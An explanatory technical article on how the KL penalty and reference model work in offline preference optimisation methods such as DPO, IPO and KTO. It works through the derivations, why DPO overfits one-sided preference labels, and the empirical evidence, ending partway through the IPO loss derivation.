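# KL regularisation in offline preference optimisation: DPO, IPO and KTO

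## Preference pairs, the reference model and the KL penalty

Offline preference optimisation methods fine-tune a language model on a fixed set of human judgements. Raters compare or grade responses, and training raises the probability of the kind they like. The model generates no new text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced the best-known of these methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Identity preference optimisation (IPO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) followed soon afterwards.

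DPO, IPO and KTO all build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to score highly with a learned judge of quality, and the model is penalised for drifting from its starting version. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. DPO, IPO and KTO keep the coefficient and the starting model in their formulas, but none of them applies the penalty itself.

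### Policies, pairs and fixed datasets

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, here a distribution over responses to a prompt. The logarithm of π(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Offline training relies on being able to compute this sum in one pass through the model for any response, including one written by a person or another model.

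*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) divides the usual training of a language model into three stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token on a large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning continues this task on text closer to the intended use, often instructions paired with suitable answers. Preference training comes last. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples to imitate, but it cannot show that one passable answer is better than another.

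The last stage starts with two copies of the fine-tuned model. Training updates the parameters of one copy, while the other stays frozen as the reference model, π_ref. Developers measure how far the trained copy drifts from this reference.

Preference data come in triples: a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (the "winner") and a rejected response y_l (the "loser"). For example, the prompt might be a long forum post and the responses two summaries of it. The source of the two responses is called the behaviour policy, μ. Rafailov and colleagues take μ to be the reference model, while other work allows a different source, such as an older model or a public dataset.

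Raters disagree, so a preference between two responses is a probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, defines p*(y ≻ y′|x) as the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′. A dataset usually records only one rater's choice for each pair, so a pair on which raters would split 80 to 20 typically appears as a single win for one side.

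In *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) separate online from offline methods by where the training examples come from. An online method repeatedly generates responses from the current policy, obtains scores for them and updates the policy on the result. An offline method trains on data collected beforehand, so it doesn't need to generate text or run a separate scoring model during training. However, it gets no examples of what the policy would write after being updated.

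### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, most methods assume that each response has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r(x, y), and that preferences depend on differences in reward. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes this precise:

p(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any real number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a reward gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. No finite gap gives exactly 1, which causes a problem for DPO when all the recorded labels for a pair are the same.

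Preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward. This does no harm in RLHF and is useful in DPO.

The model also cannot represent a cycle in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that human preferences do contain such cycles, for instance when different qualities decide different comparisons.

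In the first stage of RLHF, developers fit the Bradley–Terry model by training a reward model, usually itself a language model with a numerical output, to minimise the average of −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over the dataset. This is logistic regression on reward differences. DPO uses the same loss but replaces r with a different expression.

### The RLHF objective and its penalty

The second stage of RLHF searches for the policy that maximises

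J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where E averages over prompts from the dataset and responses drawn from π. The positive number β sets the strength of regularisation, that is, of the pull towards the reference model. For one prompt, the KL divergence is

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π.

The quantity inside the average is the log ratio of one response. It is positive if training has made the response more probable than under the reference model, and negative if less probable. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The average over the policy's own responses, however, is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy and the reference model have identical distributions.

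KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.99995 and 0.00005. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the "reverse" KL divergence used in the RLHF objective, is 0.69 nats. KL(π_ref ‖ π), the "forward" one, is 4.3 nats, because it averages over the reference model's responses, half of which the policy now almost never produces. The reverse form penalises the policy only lightly for abandoning a response, but heavily for placing probability where the reference model had almost none, and infinitely where the reference model had none at all.

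The direction of the KL divergence also determines which samples are needed to estimate it. The reverse divergence is an average over the policy's outputs, so estimating it requires fresh samples from the policy. The forward divergence needs only samples from the reference model, which developers can collect once and reuse. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes this difference central to its comparison of online and offline methods.

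Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to language models, gave several reasons for penalising drift from the reference model. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy within that range. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty also works as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for keeping some variety in its responses.

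Ziegler and colleagues gave a third reason for the KL penalty. In their experiments on writing style, raters judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic by keeping the policy close to the reference model. The penalty was therefore part of the task definition, and it would have been needed even with a perfect reward model for style.

The KL penalty makes the best policy for a given reward spread its probability over multiple responses to each prompt, instead of putting it all on the highest-scoring one.

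### The optimal policy in closed form

An exact formula gives that distribution. Fix one prompt and write the objective as a single average over responses drawn from π:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The reward r equals β log exp(r/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · E[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

The expression under π(y|x) is positive for every response the reference model can produce, but it does not add up to one, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its total repairs that. The total is the partition function, Z(x), the sum over all responses y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and the repaired distribution is

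π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x).

Substituting π* back in gives the form in which *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the objective:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ).

The first term does not depend on π. The second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. The argument is valid only if Z(x) is finite and the distributions give positive probability to the same responses.

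The best policy, π*, multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference model therefore keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is a prior belief about what good text looks like, the reward is the evidence, and π* is the posterior.

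A smaller β lets the optimal policy move further from the reference model. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0, then at β = 1 the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. At β = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger and the probability is almost 1.

| β | Probability of the better response | KL divergence from the reference model (nats) |
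|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.69 |

The formula depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimum unchanged. Whether a value such as β = 0.1 is strong or weak regularisation therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

The reference model need not be even-handed, and comparing log-odds shows how much its starting point counts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the closed form for a pair of responses as

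log( π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) ) = log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β.

The optimum adds the reward gap divided by β to the reference model's log-odds. Suppose that in the example above the reference model had given the better response a probability of only 0.01. At β = 1 the optimum raises this to 0.027, and the worse response remains far more likely. The better response becomes the more likely one only when β falls below about 0.22. By design, the penalty outweighs a modest difference in reward when the reference model strongly favours one response.

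### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The closed form specifies the best policy, but computing it is infeasible for a language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token responses. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy in small steps.

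Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in reverse. Instead of starting from a reward and asking for the best policy, they started from a policy and asked which reward would make it the best. Taking logarithms of the closed form and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The intractable sum is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses, and both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x). Subtraction removes it:

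r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

(A rating of a single response offers no second reward to subtract, and KTO has to find a substitute.)

The right-hand side is βh, where the margin h is the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers y_w is then σ(βh), with h computed from the optimal policy.

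The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and fits it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood. The DPO loss is

L(π) = −E[ log σ(βh) ], where h = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ),

and E averages over the triples in the dataset. This is the reward model's logistic loss again, with β times the log ratio standing where the reward stood. That quantity is the implicit reward, and it explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Training the policy and fitting the reward have become one operation.

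In the two-response example with β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 and the reference probabilities are both 0.5, so the implicit rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. Each is lower than the true reward, 1 or 0, by the same 0.62, which is log Z, so their difference is still exactly 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the implicit reward at the optimum as the true reward shifted by a term that depends only on the prompt. This shift does not change the preferences or the best policy.

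### The gradient, and where the reference model enters

Differentiating the loss shows what a training step does. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the reference model is frozen, so its terms vanish when h is differentiated. What remains is

∇L = −β · E[ σ(−βh) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ) ].

Gradient descent moves against ∇L, so the bracketed term gives the direction of the update, towards a higher log-probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response. The reference model appears only in the factor σ(−βh), which gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1 and does not affect that direction.

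At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so h = 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. As the margin on a pair grows, its weight shrinks. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' published code, a margin of 10 nats reduces the weight to 0.27 and a margin of 30 nats reduces it to 0.05. A margin of 10 nats means that the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of about 22,000. With β = 1, a margin of only 1 nat reduces the weight to 0.27, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model before a pair loses its influence.

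The weight depends on how far the policy's log-odds have moved from the reference model's, not on the policy's log-odds alone. For example, consider two pairs on which the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability 2 nats higher than the rejected one. If the reference model gave both responses in the first pair equal probability, then h = 2 and, at β = 1, the weight is 0.12. If it favoured the preferred response in the second pair by 4 nats, then h = −2 and the weight is 0.88. The policy ranks both pairs correctly by the same margin, but the loss gives much more weight to the second pair because the policy's margin there is smaller than the reference model's.

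For a pair on which raters disagree, the weights also determine where training stops. Suppose 73 per cent of raters prefer y to y′ and the dataset records many of their votes. Each vote for y raises the margin h with weight σ(−βh), and each vote for y′ lowers it with weight σ(βh). These effects balance when σ(βh) = 0.73, so βh = 1, which is the reward gap that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to a 73 per cent preference. The margin therefore settles at 1/β, the same value as at the RLHF optimum. This balance depends on the minority votes, so a pair with no recorded disagreement has no such stopping point.

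### When DPO and RLHF agree

Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. They compare the RLHF objective, with the matching reward, to an ideal form of the DPO loss that uses the true preference probabilities instead of sampled labels.

Yang and colleagues dispute that this is enough. They argue that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The log-odds formula shows that a badly skewed reference model can prevent this, in which case DPO can lower its loss while the policy still favours the rejected response. The observation is correct and matters in practice, but it is weaker as an argument that DPO and RLHF differ. The substitution behind the DPO loss holds for any reference odds, and Yang and colleagues themselves note that RLHF arrives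 at a policy with the same wrong ordering, so the problem comes from the shared objective and the choice of reference model.

The more serious gaps are between the ideal policy and a trainable one. The closed form assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, but a neural network has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can go wrong with a small example. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the policy has a single parameter, θ. Raising θ makes the first response more probable and the second, which has the highest reward, less probable.

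If nearly all the comparisons in the dataset set the first response against the third, DPO raises θ to fit them. With β = 1 and only those comparisons, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. Maximising the RLHF objective within the same one-parameter family would lower θ and favour the best response. DPO fails here even with unlimited, error-free labels, because the policy cannot match every reward difference at once and the mix of comparisons in the dataset decides which ones it matches. A model with billions of parameters is much less constrained, so the example proves that this failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens.

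Song and colleagues observe that the claim of equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every response to every prompt, whereas supervised learning offers only a small average error on responses like those in the dataset. *f-PO* (2024), which extends DPO to other divergences, notes that the derivation also assumes the policy is already optimal, which training does not guarantee, especially early on.

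### No KL divergence in the training loop

In online RLHF, the training program calculates the KL penalty from responses the policy writes. For each token, it subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, multiplies the difference by β, and subtracts the result from the reward. Averaged over many responses, these differences estimate the KL divergence because the policy generated the text. If the policy starts to produce text that is unlikely under the reference model, that text appears in the samples and the penalty rises. Ziegler and colleagues could use this estimate to adjust β during training and hold the divergence at a chosen value.

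A DPO training step uses four numbers per pair: the log-probabilities of y_w and y_l under the policy and under the reference model. It computes the log ratio of policy to reference for each response, multiplies the difference between the two log ratios by β, applies the logistic loss and updates the parameters. The log ratios have the same form as the terms of a KL divergence, but a KL divergence is an average over responses drawn from the current policy, and DPO uses only responses that were in the dataset before training began. Song and colleagues conclude that DPO's regularisation acts only on the data distribution, and they prove that the true divergence can be infinite when the reference model does not cover the space of responses well. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the KL constraint holds at the optimal solution but does not restrain the policy during training before it gets there.

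DPO training never computes a KL divergence. The coefficient β and the reference model appear in the loss because Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the optimum of a KL-penalised objective, and the penalty constrains the trained policy only as far as that argument about the optimum holds.

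## Why DPO overfits when preferences are one-sided

The reference model restrains a DPO-trained policy only if a policy close to the reference minimises the loss. Azar and colleagues showed that this condition fails when one response in a pair always wins. The loss then has no minimum at any finite margin, and continued training drives the losing response's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β. The policy overfits, matching the recorded labels so closely that the reference model no longer restrains it.

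### From a unanimous preference to a zero probability

Suppose every rater prefers y to y′, so that p*(y ≻ y′) = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only an infinite reward gap gives this probability, and the gap stays infinite when divided by any β. The optimal policy therefore gives y′ zero probability, even if the reference model strongly favoured it.

More generally, if a share p of raters prefers y, the optimal margin is logit(p)/β, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). The table below applies this to a prompt with only two possible responses, each with probability 1/2 under the reference model.

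| Share of raters preferring y | Optimal margin (nats) | Probability of y′ at β = 1 | Probability of y′ at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.39/β | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 4.60/β | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 6.91/β | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

Azar and colleagues write that the KL regularisation weakens as preferences become more deterministic. At β = 10 this happens slowly, and the regularisation fails abruptly only when the preference is exactly one-sided. Even when 999 raters in 1,000 reject y′, it still has a third of the probability, and it falls to 1 per cent only when p is within about 10^−20 of 1. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the difference between exactly and nearly one-sided preferences matters less, because an 80 per cent preference already reduces the probability of y′ to about one in a million.

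DPO overfits one-sided preferences because the logit has no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the logit, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9933. An objective built on logits gives these two changes equal weight, although the first means that one more rater in ten prefers the response and the second means that about one more in 300 does.

### Small samples make mixed preferences look unanimous

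Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, note that preferences between responses are almost never deterministic in practice, and they found that DPO's loss behaves reasonably well. They are probably right that raters' preferences are rarely deterministic, but DPO is trained on recorded labels, and a handful of labels can all agree even when the wider population of raters is divided.

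If 80 per cent of raters prefer y, three independent labels all favour y with probability 0.8³, or 0.51. With three labels, DPO's fitted margin can only be minus infinity, −0.69/β, 0.69/β or infinity. The correct margin is 1.39/β, but the most likely fitted value is infinity. Even with ten labels, all of them favour y 11 per cent of the time.

A pair with only one label is always one-sided. In the same example, one in five such pairs records the minority's choice, and for those pairs the loss drives the probability of the response that most raters prefer towards zero. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that some public preference datasets have two responses and one label for each prompt. They show that the policies minimising the DPO loss on such data do not depend on the reference model for any positive β.

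Some datasets have one-sided labels by design. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026), for example, applies DPO to deterministic synthetic choices and treats the Bradley–Terry likelihood as a fitting criterion instead of a model of human disagreement. More labels per pair would not help, because every label would be the same.

The theorems that connect DPO to RLHF also do not cover one-sided records. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods share an optimum even when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, but only if some finite reward function minimises the reward model's loss. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) similarly assumes that the relevant log ratios are finite and that some policy attains the minimum of the DPO loss on the dataset. Training a sufficiently flexible policy on pairs labelled only once violates both assumptions.

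### Where the probability goes

With one-sided preferences, DPO pushes down the probability of the rejected response but barely constrains that of the preferred one. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses a dataset in which each pair has one label and no response appears in more than one pair, using a policy with a separate parameter for every response. For any β, the loss approaches its lower limit as the rejected responses' probability falls to zero, provided that every preferred response keeps some probability. An optimal policy could therefore give the preferred responses a combined probability of 0.1 per cent and put the other 99.9 per cent on text that appears nowhere in the dataset.

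Fisch and colleagues used a bag-of-words policy, which scores a response by its word counts and ignores their order, to show how DPO can shift probability from the preferred response to one outside the pair. Suppose the preferred response is "the very good cat" and the rejected one is "the very bad cat". DPO raises the score of "good", lowers that of "bad" and doesn't change the scores of the shared words. The four-word response that gains most is "good good good good". As "good" takes up most of the probability, the other three words in the preferred response become improbable, so that response becomes less likely. The effect is strongest for pairs that differ in only a few words. A real language model takes word order and context into account, so the example shows a possible mechanism but does not predict how often it occurs.

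### The three-action experiments

Azar and colleagues tested their argument on a policy small enough to follow exactly. It chooses among three responses, a, b and c, with no prompt. It has one parameter per response, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. Each run lasted 18,000 steps and used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01 and mini-batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

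In one dataset, a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c, once each. DPO put all the probability on a at every β tested. No comparison lowers a's parameter, because a never loses. Response b wins once and loses once, but moving the three parameters further apart lowers the DPO loss on all three comparisons at once, so training keeps separating them.

Tang and colleagues repeated this experiment at β = 1 with six different losses. The policy converged on a under DPO's logistic loss, the exponential loss and the Savage loss. It stayed closer to the reference model under the hinge, truncated quadratic and squared losses, the last of which IPO uses. The first three losses keep falling as the margin grows, whereas the other three flatten out or rise once the margin passes a target. The problem therefore affects a whole class of losses, including DPO's.

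In the other experiment, one response never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO reduced its probability to zero at every β. They expect this case to be more common in real data than a response that beats all others, because a small dataset drawn from a huge number of possible responses will contain many that never win.

However, the dataset printed for this experiment cannot produce that result. It contains two comparisons, one in which a beats b and one in which b beats a, and c appears in neither. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the parameters of a and b, so c's parameter receives no gradient. The gradients from the two comparisons cancel when a and b are equally likely, so a policy that starts by giving each response a probability of one third should stay close to that. The November 2023 preprint by Azar and colleagues has the same dataset as the 2024 conference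 version. They explain in their appendix that when a response is absent from the data, the loss does not determine its probability.

The most likely explanation is a misprint. Adding a comparison in which c loses to b would give the reported outcome, with a and b at one half each and c at zero. It would also fit the statement in the text that a and c were never compared. The general claim still holds if it is limited to responses that have lost at least one comparison.

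### Training time, and why β still matters

These results describe where training ends if it continues indefinitely, but real training runs stop. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, solved for the growth of the margin on a single one-sided pair under gradient descent with very small steps. After a long time t, the margin is approximately

(1/β) · log( β²t ),

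so it grows without limit, but ever more slowly. Their exact solution also gives the time needed to reach a margin h from a start at zero, which is ( e^(βh) + βh − 1 ) / β². A margin of 10 nats takes about 270 units of time at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 1. At β = 5 it takes about 2 × 10^20, which no training run could reach.

Fisch and colleagues write that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but cannot change which solution it approaches. The figures above show that the difference in speed can be large enough to determine the outcome. They probably overstate this difference for real training, though, because Adam enlarges its steps when gradients become small. Adam's larger steps may also help explain why DPO reached the extreme policy so reliably in the three-action experiments.

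Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the overfitting, but it is imprecise because the policy does not overfit all pairs at the same rate. In the bag-of-words analysis, stopping early enough to avoid overfitting pairs of similar responses leaves the policy underfitted on pairs of more distinct responses.

Early stopping can also make DPO and RLHF arrive at different policies. Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen when training restricts which policies are reachable, whether through early stopping, weight decay or limited model capacity. In a simulation with three responses, they added the same weight-decay penalty to both methods. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and moved further apart as it grew. Early stopping does keep a DPO policy near the reference model, but that policy may not be the best one under the KL-penalised objective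 from which DPO was derived.

### Parameters shared across prompts

The proofs and the three-action experiments give each response its own parameter. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a label on one pair also affects others. Suppose that 1,000 prompts each have a brief and a long answer, with one label per prompt, and that 800 of the labels favour the brief answer. If the policy could change only its general tendency towards brevity, the labels would act as 1,000 labels on a single pair, and the margin would settle at 1.39/β, the correct value for an 80 per cent preference. A policy that could memorise every prompt would instead push each prompt's margin towards infinity in favour of the answer its label prefers.

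Real models fall between these extremes. More parameters and more passes over the same data bring them closer to memorisation.

The same issue limits how far noisy labels can protect DPO. Xu and colleagues prove that if a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random, the DPO margin settles at log((1 − ε)/ε)/β instead of growing indefinitely. Their proof averages over the noise, which treats each pair as if it had both correct and flipped labels, with a fraction ε flipped. When each pair has one fixed label, flipping it only reverses the direction in which the margin grows. Noise can then limit the margins only if conflicting labels on different pairs affect the same parameters.

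Label smoothing supplies the missing minority votes by treating every label as wrong with a small probability ε. This makes the optimal margin finite and dependent on β again. With ε = 0.05, the margin is 2.94/β, or about 29 nats at β = 0.1. However, label smoothing assumes the same level of disagreement for every pair.

Sharing parameters can also do harm. According to Xu and colleagues, the pairs that the policy has not yet learned come to dominate the updates as the learned pairs lose weight. If those updates conflict with what the policy learned from easier pairs, the margins on those easier pairs can shrink again.

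### What a separate reward model adds

RLHF trains its reward model with the same logistic loss on the same labels, so an infinite reward gap would minimise that loss too. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids the problem because the reward model is underfitted in practice. Its gaps are still finite when training ends, partly because developers regularise it. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo et al., 2024) repeats the point that dropping the learned reward removes an important source of regularisation.

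The KL penalty works as intended when the reward is finite. If the learned rewards for two responses differ by 3, the RLHF optimum has a margin of 3/β, which is 30 nats at β = 0.1 and 0.3 nats at β = 10. Developers who see too much drift can therefore raise β and keep the same reward model.

RLHF's protection comes from fitting the reward and moving the policy in separate stages, not from its loss. A DPO run stopped when βh = 3 would have the same margin on that pair. In RLHF, developers can use held-out comparisons to decide when to stop training the reward model, and then decide how far the policy should move, whereas a single DPO run determines both at once.

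Fisch and colleagues reintroduced a separate reward model to offline training. They trained it first, then trained the policy to minimise the squared difference between the reward gap and βh. Because the reward gap is finite, the policy has a finite target margin. Their main test used a small PaLM 2 model on a summarisation task, with 30,000 comparisons labelled by another reward model, whose labels they treated as ground truth. They varied the share of comparisons won by the longer summary from 20 to 80 per cent.

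Their method beat DPO and IPO on data with a length bias, particularly when it also allowed for uncertainty about the reward. On unbiased data, all the methods did about equally well. If one-sided labels had done serious damage by themselves, a finite reward target should have helped on the unbiased data too. But they used a validation set to select models, so they may have picked DPO policies from before the damage occurred and missed it.

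Explicit reward models may also generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. Fisch and colleagues cite evidence for this, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) investigates the cause of the gap.

### Evidence from language models

Xu and colleagues tested their theory on language models from five families and confirmed its prediction that DPO margins keep growing, while IPO's settle at a finite value. They had to fit one constant to match the theory to full-scale training, so the experiments support the predicted pattern of growth more than its exact speed. Large margins don't necessarily make a policy bad. In the summarisation experiments of Tang and colleagues, DPO's loss performed about as well as losses with a finite target, given a suitable β.

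Other studies report damage to the policy itself. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for an agent that handles tasks in areas such as air travel, retail and banking. One configuration overfitted, and its banking score fell to 0.01. The paper warns that the margin can be high even when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model, a possibility that the analysis by Fisch and colleagues allows for. It found the preferred response's own log ratio more informative than the margin for choosing a checkpoint.

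*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) more closely matches the one-sided case. For each prompt in its dataset, a rater chose one of four responses. The chosen response was then paired with each of the other three, so it won every comparison, like response a in the three-action experiment. In one setting, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained at β = 0.05 ended its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself. Raising β to 0.2 solved the problem. The best checkpoint generally came after a single pass through the data.

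The choice of β also had a large effect in *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), where a model judged its own answers to create preference pairs. At β = 0.1, the trained model solved 5.06 per cent of problems at the first attempt. The best configuration, at β = 5, solved 13.56 per cent, still worse than supervised fine-tuning. The paper suggests that the noisy labels made stronger regularisation necessary. This fits the account of training speed above, since a larger β slows how fast margins grow on wrongly labelled pairs as well as correct ones.

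Longer training can hurt too. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that DPO did worse when trained on its full dataset than on 100,000 samples. The paper suggests overfitting as a possible explanation but does not test it. None of these studies compared training on the same pairs with one label each and with many labels each. That comparison would separate the effect of one-sided records from the effects of noise and general drift.

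## How IPO keeps the penalty in force

DPO's margins can grow without limit because its loss fits log-odds, which become infinite when all the labels for a pair agree. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the log-odds with a quantity that never exceeds 1, so every pair has a finite target margin. Azar and colleagues derived IPO as a special case of an objective that also covers RLHF and DPO.

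### The ΨPO objective

The general objective, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO), has no separate reward and works directly with preference probabilities. For one prompt, the best policy maximises

The objective is to maximise E[ Ψ( p*(y ≻ y′) ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), where y is drawn from π and y′ from μ.

The objective compares the policy's response y with a response y′ from the behaviour policy μ. The function Ψ converts the probability that y is preferred to y′ into a score, and it can be any non-decreasing function. The KL penalty is the same as in RLHF.

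If Ψ is the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus the mean reward under μ, and that mean does not depend on y. The objective therefore has the same optimum as DPO and as RLHF with reward r.

IPO uses the identity, Ψ(q) = q, so a response's score is its average win rate against the behaviour policy, p*(y ≻ μ). Raising the probability of winning by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score, whether it started at 0.5 or at 0.9. The average win rate is also defined when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same majority, and μ produces each equally often, then all three have a win rate of 0.5 and IPO leaves the reference model unchanged.

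### Why a bounded score matters

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference model. The reference model has zero penalty, so the optimal policy's gain in win rate over it must be at least as large as the optimal policy's penalty. That gain is at most 1, so β times the KL divergence is also at most 1. The divergence is therefore at most 1/β, or 0.1 nats at β = 10. Log-odds are unbounded, so they give no such limit.

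Other bounded choices of Ψ would also limit the divergence. Azar and colleagues chose the identity as a particularly natural one, and it leads to a simple loss.

Developers could optimise the IPO objective with ordinary RLHF by training a reward model to predict win rates and then running reinforcement learning. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both steps, as DPO does.

### From the objective to the loss

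The IPO objective has the same form as the RLHF objective, with p*(y ≻ μ) as the reward, so the closed form for the optimal policy still applies. Write g(y) for p*(y ≻ μ). Then

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( g(y)/β ) / Z.

Taking logarithms for two responses and subtracting removes Z, as in DPO:

h*(y, y′) = ( g(y) − g(y′) ) / β,

where h(y, y′) is the log ratio of y minus the log ratio of y′. DPO would now put the reward difference into the Bradley–Terry model. IPO instead treats the equation as a regression target and penalises the squared error, averaged over pairs drawn from μ:

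L(π) = E[ ( h(y, y′) − ( g(y) − g(y′) )/β )² ].

This loss is zero at π*, but nobody knows the win rates. Estimating g(y) for one response would take many comparisons against other responses, and a dataset often has only one. Azar and colleagues replace the unknown difference with the recorded label I, which is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if the rater preferred y′:

E[ ( h(y, y′) − I/β )² ].

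The loss that uses the win-rate difference and the loss that uses the label differ only by a constant when averaged over all pairs, provided that y and y′ are independent samples from the same distribution. The two quantities need not match for a single pair. For example, two equally good responses have a win-rate difference of 0, while the label between them averages 0.5.

To see why, expand both squares. The h² terms are identical, and the terms without h do not depend on the policy, so only the products of h with the target matter. Let a(y) be the log ratio of y, so that h = a(y) − a(y′). In the loss with labels, the product is

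E[ h · I ] = E[ a(y) · I ] − E[ a(y′) · I ].

In the first term on the right, averaging I over y′ gives g(y). In the second, averaging I over y gives 1 − g(y′), the probability that y′ loses. Since y and y′ have the same distribution, we can rename y′ as y in the second term, and the two terms combine to give E[ a(y) · (2g(y) − 1) ].
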